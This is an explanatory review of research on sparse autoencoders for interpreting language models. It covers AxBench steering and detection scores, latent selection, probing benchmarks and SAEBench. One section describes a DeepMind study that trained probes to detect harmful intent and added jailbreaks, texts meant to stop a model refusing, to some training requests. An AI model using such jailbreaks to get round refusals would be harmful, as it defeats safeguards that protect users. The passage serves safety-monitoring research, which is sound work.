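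In one example, the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" and the request was to explain natural selection. A prompted model compared natural selection to a sculptor revealing beauty. It received ratings of 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5, their harmonic mean. The SAE-steered model described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic participants and received 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2. Another method produced gibberish about friends and music and scored 0.

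The second rating, the "instruct score", measures less than its name suggests because the judge is told to consider only whether the answer is on topic, regardless of how informative it is. A steered model could get its facts wrong and still receive a 2.

Every method that changes activations also needs a strength, which is the multiple of the direction it adds. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths. For each method and concept, they used five of the ten requests to choose the best strength and reported its score on the other five. Higher strengths always made the answers less relevant to the request, so the best strength balances the steering effect against relevance.

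AxBench's judge is about as reliable as one human rater. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a check by the AxBench team in which five people each rated 30 steered answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with the judge's. These correlations are moderate, but averaging over 500 concepts cancels out most of the random error.

Averaging over many answers does not remove a judge's systematic errors. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found answers that contained the concept but got a 0 from the judge, GPT-4o-mini. A model steered towards "training" drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, and one steered towards "Spain" wrote a code comment in Spanish. Their small trial with students found no clear evidence that the judge favours some methods over others. It still might, because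 GPT-4o-mini also writes the steering prompts and the positive training examples, and may score text like its own higher.

### The first results

The table shows both scores, averaged over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
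| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.426 | – |
| Input × gradient | 0.246 | – |

In the detection column, prompting means that GPT-4o-mini reads the passage and rates whether the concept is there. In the steering column, it means that GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to mention the concept, which goes before the user's request. Neither method uses the model's activations. Finetuning trains the model itself on the positive examples. LoRA and LoReFT are forms of finetuning that need less compute because they train only a few added parameters. Wu and colleagues had the resources to run full finetuning only on the smaller model, with 20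 concepts.

PCA uses the direction along which the activations of the positive examples vary most. LAT does the same with the differences between the activations of random pairs of examples. The supervised steering vector is a direction trained to make the model more likely to generate the positive examples.

The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries. The plain version uses the latent whose description supplied the concept as the detector, while for the other version Wu and colleagues picked the latent that best separated the 144 labelled training examples.

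### Counting words does almost as well

In detection, a simple baseline classifier that counts the words in a passage, without using the language model, scored 0.914. The best method, difference-in-means, scored 0.942, which closes only about a third of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

Wu and colleagues attribute the baseline's success to statistical biases in text written by language models. Some of these biases seem to come from how the data is generated. GPT-4o-mini writes the positive examples and Gemma writes the ordinary negatives, so a classifier can succeed in part by detecting which model wrote the text. It can also use subject matter, since about a third of the concepts concern code or mathematics and their positive examples answer requests of that kind, while 70% of the ordinary negatives answer requests for prose.

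A detection score above 0.9 on AxBench is therefore weak evidence that a method has found how the model represents a concept. The method may instead be relying on the surface cues that word counts capture, which are also present in the activations. A difference between scores of 0.91 and 0.94 is hard to interpret for the same reason.

A low score is easier to interpret. Plain SAEs scored 0.695 on a task that a word counter can do, so something was wrong with them. Most of the problem seems to be how latents were matched to descriptions. When latents were chosen using labelled examples instead, the score rose to 0.917, which means that the dictionary often contained a good detector under another description. But choosing latents this way removes the SAE's main attraction, because it then needs labelled examples like any supervised method.

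Wu and colleagues also tested detection with 3,600 extra negative examples, so only about 1% of the passages were positive. This is closer to real text, where most concepts are rare, and it might have favoured SAEs, because their latents are mostly inactive. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, and SAEs still did poorly.

The two gradient methods at the bottom of the table have AUROCs below 0.5. Input × gradient scores 0.246, but reversing its ranking would give 0.754, better than a plain SAE, so the low score does not mean that the ranking carries no information.

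### Why good detectors can steer badly

The methods in the table rank differently on detection and steering. A linear probe and difference-in-means do not differ significantly in detecting concepts, but the probe's steering score is less than half that of difference-in-means. Using labels to choose an SAE latent raises the detection score by 0.22 but slightly lowers the steering score.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two entries,

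$$x_1 = c + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and $n$ is something unrelated that varies from text to text. The best detector is the direction (1, −1), because $x_1 - x_2 = c$ exactly. A probe, trained to separate the classes, would find it. The second entry says nothing about the concept, but it helps the probe to cancel the noise. Adding (1, −1) to an activation, however, lowers $x_2$ as well as raising $x_1$, and so also changes whatever $n$ stands for. Averaging over many texts gives the classes a difference in means of (1, 0), which is a worse detector, since it reads $c + n$, but changes only the concept.

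Jørgensen and Hansen point to the same distinction within an SAE. They take the decoder's directions as the better representation of features because the encoder's weights, which are used for detection, may include such corrections. AxBench likewise uses the encoder for detection and the decoder for steering.

The direction a detector finds may also play no part in what the model writes, if the model has finished using the information by the layer the detector reads or uses it only to work out something else. Training on detection doesn't prevent this, because the labels describe the text rather than the model's later behaviour.

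Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1 to do both jobs with one direction, $w$. For each token, it computes a detection score $a_i = \text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$ from the activation $h_i$. During training, it averages the $k$ highest scores in the text, and adds this average times $w$ to every activation. It then adjusts $w$ to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \lambda \sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} a_i$$

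Here $x$ is the request and $y_t$ is token $t$ of a positive example. The first term falls when the added direction makes the model more likely to write the example. The second term pushes the direction to respond to only a few tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, ReFT-r1 scored fairly close to prompting. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting's score rose from about 0.71 to 1.07, presumably because the larger model follows instructions better, but ReFT-r1 had no similar gain.

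Later evidence casts doubt on Wu and colleagues' suggestion that learning detection and steering together may be the key to progress. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained an ordinary steering vector on the positive examples, with no detection component. At layer 20 it scored 0.504 on the smaller model and 0.633 on the larger, compared with 0.509 and 0.630 for ReFT-r1, which learns both.

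That vector is also closely related to the supervised steering vector, which scored almost nothing on AxBench (0.026 in the table). To save computing time, Wu and colleagues used detection performance to choose the training settings for the methods that can detect concepts, but their own results show that detection performance poorly predicts steering performance. The low score therefore probably reflects those settings more than the method itself. In tests at layer 20 of the smaller model, Yang and colleagues later found that a supervised steering vector improved the overall score by 0.36.

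### Can a better choice of latent rescue SAEs?

SAE researchers could naturally reply that AxBench had used the wrong latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) divides latents into input features, which track patterns in the model's input, and output features, which influence its output.

To tell them apart, they first find the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most promotes when they pass it straight to the model's output layer. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience," with and without strong steering. From the list, they take the token that the model ranks highest, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and compute

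$$S_{out} = \left(1 - \frac{r'}{V}\right)p' - \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

where the primes mark the steered run. A latent that lifts a token on its list to the top of the ranking with a probability of 0.8 scores about 0.8. The test needs no examples of the concept.

Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores are typical of the first half of the network and high output scores of the last third. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, a latent in layer 8 that activates on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it has no visible effect at low strength, and at high strength it makes the model repeat "school school school", as if the word before had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an output score of 0.81, and at the right strength it makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy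 hair. This split between input and output scores fits the pattern in AxBench, where the latents chosen by their labels were good at recognising text.

Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B, leaving out latents with low output scores.

| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues measured it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues measured it, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
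| SAE, only latents with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. Part of the improvement came before they removed any latents. From their own starting point, choosing latents raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that a different sample of requests, or instability in the judge, might explain the higher starting point. But *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports a rerun in which the prompting result reproduced well.

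The steering prompts in that 2026 paper scored 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B, against 1.075 in the original. Noise in the judge alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between 0.140 and 0.387, and nobody has identified the cause.

The filtered score also covers fewer concepts. When a latent fails the test, its concept drops out of the average, while the scores of ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting include all 500 concepts. In a random sample of latents from all layers, even a cut-off of 0.01, a tenth of the one in the table, removed about 60%. A fair comparison would score the other methods on the remaining concepts only. Arad and colleagues do show that a test that takes little compute can predict which latents will steer well. This helps someone who wants to steer with an SAE, unless the latent for the concept they want fails the test.

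Jørgensen and Hansen instead took their labels from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured the share of each post's tokens on which a latent was active, and predicted a tag whenever this share passed a threshold. They matched latents to tags using an adjusted F1 score that heavily penalises false alarms. After dropping tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best pairs.

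With these pairs, steering Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums, but it remained below prompting. The result held up reasonably well at a layer and on forums not used for tuning, though steering failed on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs.

Several things besides better labels could have raised the scores. A tag like "baseball" is a simpler target than many Neuronpedia descriptions, and prompting also scored higher on the new concepts. LoRA probably would have too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not retrain it, so they compared SAEs on Stack Exchange tags with LoRA on AxBench's original concepts. They also kept only the best matches from a large pool, whereas LoRA had to handle every concept it was given.

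The AxBench paper describes choosing the steering strength "independently for every concept", which contradicts Jørgensen and Hansen's other explanation for its low SAE scores, that it used a single strength for all latents. The two studies instead differ in how much evidence they used to choose the strength. Wu and colleagues had five answers per strength, while Jørgensen and Hansen generated 20 and repeatedly split them into answers for choosing and answers for scoring. Less noisy choices should help any method that has a strength to set.

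Two of Jørgensen and Hansen's checks nevertheless support the claim that their selection works. On the concept rating alone, SAEs nearly caught up with prompting, which easier tags would not explain by themselves. When they went back to the Neuronpedia descriptions, the latents they had selected still steered better than random ones. Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference, so selecting latents by their agreement with human labels seems to work without it. This fits poorly with Arad and colleagues' emphasis on output.

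Later work has not settled how to choose latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best policy, and that latents pointing in a similar direction to a probe can steer about as well. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how strongly a latent must be steered to have an effect. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 2.7% of latents had no effect even at the highest strength, compared with 46% at layer 36. Choosing a late layer, where output features are common, evidently does not guarantee easy steering.

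Together, the replies show that AxBench understated what SAEs can do when someone chooses the latents carefully. They do not overturn its ranking of SAEs below prompting, and the strongest reply relies on human labels.

### Newer methods and broader tests

Methods that learn from examples have since scored higher than prompting on AxBench's own metric. In Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison, their method, A-PSR, achieved the best results.

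| Steering score at layer 20 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, one direction | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

RePS trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. HyperSteer uses a second network that turns a description of the concept into a steering direction. A-PSR imitates prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte compared a model's activations on the same answer with and without a steering prompt, and found that the prompt changes some tokens strongly and barely touches others. Ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. A-PSR instead computes the amount for each token from the activation $h$ itself,

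$$h' = h + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(h \cdot w + b)\,z$$

where $z$ is the steering direction, $\alpha$ is the overall strength, and $w$ and $b$ set how strongly each token is steered. It does this at every layer. Training adjusts $z$, $w$ and $b$ until the activations resemble those of a prompted model, while $\alpha$ remains a setting that the user chooses.

A-PSR's lead over prompting is clearer on the smaller model than on the larger one, where it is 0.045. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), which tests another new method, reports a standard error of about 0.024 for its average scores. If the scores in the table are similarly noisy, the 0.045 lead could be partly luck. A-PSR's gains come from stronger expression of the concept, and on the smaller model its answers became noticeably less relevant to the request.

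All the newer methods in the table start from a concept that someone has already named. AxBench doesn't score methods on finding concepts that nobody thought to list, which is what SAEs were meant to do. A method can therefore rank higher by controlling the model better, without revealing anything new about what the model represents.

AxBench's score also doesn't measure most of the damage that steering can do. Yang and colleagues released a broader benchmark, SteerScope, in October 2026 to measure it. They kept AxBench's 500 concepts and style of judging, and tested 23 methods on the same two models. Besides the strength of the concept, they tracked 11 possible side effects, including lower scores on knowledge and mathematics tests, more social bias, and changes in how often the model refuses harmful or harmless requests.

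No method that works on activations expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects on average. A-PSR did express it more strongly, but with more side effects. The average depends on how much weight each side effect gets, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. When they drew the weights evenly from all possible combinations, in over 99.8% of cases no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When the weights concentrated on a few side effects, this was true in 89% of cases on the smaller model and 92% on the larger.

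A-PSR's advantage also depends on the amount of training data. With 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, it improved the overall score by 0.63 on the smaller model and 0.91 on the larger. Prompting, which needs no examples, improved it by 0.79 and 1.06.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) finds a similar trade-off within AxBench itself. It counts only the concepts whose fluency and relevance ratings meet a set minimum. A minimum of 1.0 barely changes the scores, but above 1.2 they fall sharply, especially for the methods with the strongest steering effects.

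Other benchmarks from 2026 address narrower questions, such as whether steering towards one behaviour makes a model less safe in other respects, or whether steering works across 32 languages. SteerScope includes a small multilingual test. Yang and colleagues trained the methods on English and then gave the smaller model requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept usually appeared about as strongly as it had in English, but for 11 of the 13 methods, steering made the answers stray further from the request.

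## How far do supervised baselines outperform unsupervised methods?

AxBench's detection scores are a poor guide to how SAEs would do on ordinary classification problems, because language models wrote most of its texts and a word counter did nearly as well as the best method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly from existing datasets. One task is to decide whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and harder ones include deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one statement follows from another.

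### SAE probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help because, if latents match concepts, a probe that uses only a few latents should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data than one that uses the full activation.

All the probes used the activation of each text's last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where ordinary probes worked best. The SAE probes passed this activation through a GemmaScope SAE and applied logistic regression to the $k$ latents whose average value differed most between positive and negative training examples, with $k$ set to 16 or 128. The baselines, which used the activation directly, were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

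Both methods used the same labels, so this experiment measures the effect of replacing activations with latents. AxBench's comparison of plain SAEs with difference-in-means also measures the effect of having labels, because only difference-in-means had them.

With several methods on each side, the way of picking a winner matters. Someone who trains many SAE probes and reports whichever does best on the test data will sometimes beat the baseline by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and only then applies it to the test data. They measured how much this practitioner gains from having SAE probes:

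$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of } B \cup S) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of } B)$$

Here $B$ is the set of baselines, $S$ is the set of SAE probes, and "best" means best on the validation data. The gain can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on test. The practitioner then picks the SAE probe, and the gain on the test data is $-0.02$.

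With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. This did not surprise the researchers, who expected SAEs to be useful in harder conditions and tested four of them.

In the first test, Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training set to as few as two examples. In the second, they varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%. SAE probes brought no average gain at any setting, although the practitioner picked them on up to 40 datasets. With only a few examples, many methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of SAEs, so the practitioner mostly used SAE probes there, still with no average gain.

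They also flipped up to half of the training labels. This corrupts the validation data too, so they compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe. The SAE probe again did no better on average.

The last condition was a shift between training and test data. For eight tasks, the researchers wrote or borrowed test examples that differed from the training data, for instance by translating the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression under this shift. In one task, which was to detect the phrase "living room", the best latent scored 0.99 on English texts and 0.64 on French ones because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Its automatic description mentions living rooms and parlours but doesn't indicate this limitation. Dropping latents that OpenAI's o1 model judged irrelevant raised scores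 on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the shift had lowered them by far more.

Every experiment except the shift test gave the same overall result on Llama-3.1-8B. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes built on newer designs performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### How the early advantages disappeared

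In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels report that SAEs repeatedly seemed to have an advantage during the project, but that it shrank or vanished once the researchers built a stronger baseline. They add that they had wanted SAEs to win.

The lead that SAEs first appeared to have on some very noisy datasets came from comparing the highest SAE test score with the highest baseline test score. When the researchers had to choose a method from validation data, they couldn't reliably tell which would do better.

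Another apparent advantage of SAE probes came from using the whole text. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a single dataset about biological weapons. They took each latent's highest value over all tokens, so evidence from anywhere in the text could count. They also took the highest value of each entry in the baseline's activations, which works badly because a single entry is seldom meaningful by itself.

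Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes won on only 2.2% of datasets when both sides used the last token. When the SAE probes could use all tokens and the baseline still had only the last one, the figure rose to 19.6%. They then built a baseline that could also use every token:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

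Training sets the vector $v$, which measures how strongly the activation $x_t$ of token $t$ indicates the concept, and $q$, which determines how much weight that token gets. SAE probes beat this baseline 8.7% of the time, so more than half of their gain had come from reading more tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a sample of 60 datasets, but the three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. With either sample size, the results differ by only a handful of datasets.

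An SAE latent and logistic regression both flagged a mislabeled sentence in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. The sentence, "An example of these substances be tobacco," was marked as grammatical. The latent responded to ungrammatical sentences and was often active on ones mislabeled in this way, which also made SAEs seem unusually good at exposing faults in data. But logistic regression caught this example despite being trained on the same faulty labels.

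To check CoLA's labels, the researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with the label on 25% of them. The latent did considerably better than logistic regression on these disputed sentences. The two were about equally accurate over the whole sample, so the latent must have done worse on the rest.

In a dataset of human and AI-written text, another latent responded mainly to punctuation, which led the researchers to notice that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Logistic regression would have revealed this pattern too, since its highest scores on 2.8 million tokens of other text were mostly on punctuation. Kantamneni and Engels still found SAEs considerably easier to use for this because Neuronpedia already had descriptions of the latents. They also suspect that the baseline would miss a misleading cue that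 was only the second or third most important.

Some published results favour SAE classifiers. Gallifant and colleagues reported one for Gemma models in 2025, using baselines that read only the last token. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) agree that the choice of baseline matters. But they warn against attributing the whole disagreement to it, since the studies also differ in their data, classifiers and ways of choosing latents.

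### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a blog post about detecting harmful intent in users' requests, a task more directly useful for safety. Two of them had also worked on the 113-task study, so the studies are not fully independent.

They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, using harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. To some harmful requests they added jailbreaks, texts designed to stop a model from refusing. They also made harmless requests that look harmful, for instance by asking how many words a harmful text contains. The training set had 4,046 examples. To test whether the probes would generalise, they used another 3,850 examples from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

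Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe was perfect on familiar data and scored an AUROC of 0.999 on a new distribution. No single SAE latent could fit even the training set. SAE probes with about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar data but noticeably worse on the new distribution, and further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The researchers had expected linear probes to do better on familiar data and SAE probes to hold up better on new data.

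A sparse probe can fail because a few latents aren't enough or because the SAE has discarded information. To separate these explanations, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the activation $x$. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar data, but by 0.048 on the new distribution. The SAE had therefore lost information that mattered mostly on the new distribution.

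The reason is less clear. The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE could not find one. Or the model may have such a feature, but the SAE failed to learn it. The SAE may also represent misleading cues just as well as the real signal, so training a sparse probe on it would not favor the signal. Smith and colleagues guess that several of these causes contribute.

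The linear probe also benefited from SAEs. Before the final experiments, the team noticed a latent that responded to question marks and realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences, which a linear probe would probably have relied on. The experiment was one of several reasons the team cut back its work on SAEs.

### The size of the gap

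Some comparisons from 2026 also found better results with activations than with SAE latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on four text-classification tasks, including sentiment and news topics, Gemma-2-9B classifiers averaged 79.8% accuracy with 20 latents and 86.4% with full activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss CLaS-Bench, which tests whether steering can make Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language and stay relevant. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 on activations and 42.3 on SAE latents.

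| Task | Score | SAE | Supervised baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench detection, latent chosen by its description | AUROC | 0.695 | 0.942 |
| AxBench detection, latent chosen with labels | AUROC | 0.917 | 0.942 |
| AxBench steering, latent chosen by its description | 0–2 | 0.165 | 0.239 |
| AxBench steering, latent chosen with labels | 0–2 | 0.157 | 0.239 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, last token only | Share won | 2.2% | – |
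| Harmful intent, new distribution | AUROC | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Four text-classification tasks | Accuracy | 79.8% | 86.4% |
| Steering the output language | 0–100 | 42.3 | 84.5 |
| Chess positions | Coverage | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| SynthSAEBench | F1 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

AxBench and CLaS-Bench use difference-in-means as the supervised baseline, while the other comparisons mostly use linear or logistic probes. The SAE figure for harmful intent comes from a probe on the SAE's reconstructions.

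The rows use different scales, so the gaps between columns cannot be compared across rows. A small difference near the top of a scale can also matter a lot. At an AUROC of 0.999, a random harmful request scores below a random harmless one in about 1 of every 1,000 pairs, compared with about 50 at 0.95. On CLaS-Bench, the two methods acted on different layers, and Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the 42-point gap cannot be attributed to the SAE alone.

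Supervision doesn't guarantee good steering. When Wu and colleagues compared methods concept by concept on AxBench, counting ties as half a win, difference-in-means beat the SAE 59% of the time and ReFT-r1 beat it 82%. The linear probe, which is also supervised, beat it only 43% of the time.

AxBench gives the clearest evidence of how much labels help, because it tests the same SAE with and without them. Using labels to choose the latent closes 90% of the gap between the SAE and difference-in-means on detection, but none of the gap on steering. Labels can still be useful for steering, since Jørgensen and Hansen used human tags to find latents that steer well.

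A labelled concept is often spread over several latents. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reuses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks and reports that, for one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, average AUROC rises from 0.79 with one latent to 0.86 with five.

Supervised methods also outperform unsupervised ones on *MIB*'s causal variables. But none of the language models in the table is newer than 2024, so we can't tell from these results how large the gap is in current models.

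### Would a perfect SAE win?

A commenter discussing the 113-task study doubted that even an SAE that had found every feature of a layer exactly would beat the baselines. The model may not represent the concept at layer 20, or may not represent it as a direction. The concept may also be a mixture of many features. If a label depends on 100 features, a probe limited to 16 latents must leave out most of them, while an ordinary probe can use them all.

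Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised a similar objection to the DeepMind experiment. He thinks it tested a claim about classification more than about SAEs, namely that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He also argues that a linear probe used purely as a classifier hardly counts as interpretability, because nobody needs to understand the direction it finds. On this view, a win for probes shows that the task did not require interpretability.

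Another commenter pointed out that a model's own concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the one in the labels. An SAE that found the model's version would then score lower, even though that version would better predict the model's behaviour. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict what the model will do next, such as refusing a request.

These objections make a low probing score weaker evidence of a bad dictionary, but they do less to defend SAEs as practical tools. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, this counts against SAEs whatever the reason.

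### Finding concepts that nobody named

All these tests start with a concept specified in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this explains why SAEs underperform. The concept is an input to the method in detection and steering, but the output in discovery. For example, a researcher who asks which properties of a headline attract clicks might learn that expressions of surprise do. Surprise is a familiar idea, but it is "unknown" in Peng and colleagues' sense if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand.

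They argue that SAEs lose on known concepts because a reconstruction holds less information than the activation it copies, which leaves a classifier less to work with. This explanation is incomplete, because discarding information can help when the discarded part is noise. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do well with scarce data for this reason, but their experiment found no such benefit.

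The argument for using SAEs is stronger for discovery than for detection. An SAE produces a list of candidate concepts, which a researcher can search for those that predict an outcome. Errors also do less damage. A latent that misses half of the surprising headlines would be a bad detector, but it could still lead a researcher to the correct hypothesis that surprise matters. The researcher can then test that hypothesis without the SAE by labeling headlines for surprise directly.

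The best quantitative evidence comes from a study by Movva and colleagues, which has the same lead author as the position paper. They trained SAEs on embeddings of texts such as headlines and speeches in the US Congress, kept the latents that predicted an outcome, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from topic models, counts of short phrases or direct prompting of a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. The baselines also had to generate their own concepts, so this is a fairer comparison for SAEs than probing. But it measures discoveries about texts, and success doesn't show that latents match what a language model uses in its own computation.

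For discoveries about models, Peng and colleagues rely on a study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who used close relatives of SAEs. After a model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and interventions supported that interpretation. The finding is striking, but it comes from a case study that did not measure how often other methods would have led to the same discovery.

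Two other results are more directly about discovery. In the chess model, SAEs recovered part of the board without labels, while the higher-scoring probes needed labels for every property. In the search for faulty data, also a discovery task, logistic regression found the same problems as the SAE but took more effort.

Marks sees a further use when people know the concept but have no data that isolate it. He and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed professions from biographies and relied on gender, which was correlated with profession in its training data. They looked through the latents and removed those that concerned gender, without using gender labels. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the texts also works well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often, since the effort that goes into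 interpretability could go into collecting the missing data.

### Hidden supervision and the cost of training

SAEs are less unsupervised in practice than in principle. Researchers adjust their size, sparsity and training text until the latents look sensible, which requires human judgement about what the latents ought to be. Smith and colleagues trained theirs on chats because their task involved chats. They also tried adding the prompts used to train the probes, but this made no clear difference. An SAE also doesn't list everything a model represents. Its number of latents is fixed in advance, and the model may represent concepts that have no latent. Often the only way to search for those concepts with SAEs is to train another one.

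Training GemmaScope, a collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the Gemma models, took about $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. At $10^{14}$ operations per second, that is roughly 175,000 hours on one chip. At $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, it would cost $210,000 to $350,000, not including the cost of running the Gemma models and storing their activations. This cost covers the whole collection, which other researchers can use without paying to train it again.

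Labelled examples cost far less, at under a cent per concept, so AxBench's training data for 16,000 concepts would cost less than $160. Wu and colleagues used data on this scale to train supervised dictionaries as large as an SAE's, and anyone can add a concept to them without retraining the rest. But the 16,000 concepts came from descriptions of GemmaScope's latents, so even these supervised dictionaries depended on an SAE for their list of concepts.

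## What does SAEBench measure?

Comparisons with probes and prompting show how SAEs rank among other methods, but the designer of a new SAE also needs to know whether it improves on older ones. For years researchers mostly compared SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) argued that this comparison had misled researchers and proposed eight metrics.

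### Reconstruction at a given sparsity

Researchers can compute reconstruction error and L0 without labels. Because lowering one tends to raise the other, they trained each SAE design at several levels of sparsity, plotted error against L0, and preferred the design with the lowest curve.

Poor reconstruction is a fault because nobody can find what the SAE left out by looking at its latents. But good reconstruction with few active latents is only a proxy for latents that match features. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents, which could devote one to every activation that ever occurs. It would reconstruct perfectly with one latent active at a time (an L0 of 1), but its latents would just be a list of activations.

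Real SAEs show milder forms of the problem. In composition, features that often occur together, such as redness and triangles, are combined into a single latent for "red triangle". The SAE can then reconstruct the activation with one active latent instead of two, which improves its L0 even though it hasn't separated the two features. In feature splitting, a broad latent such as "punctuation" breaks up into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and none is left for punctuation in general.

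### The suite

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so that they could compare designs fairly. The SAEs have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with L0 values from 20 to about 1,000. Their inputs are activations from the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

The SAEs follow seven designs. The oldest uses a ReLU and a sparsity penalty. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active per token, BatchTopK keeps a fixed average number active over a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly it activates. P-annealing changes the penalty during training, and Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries.

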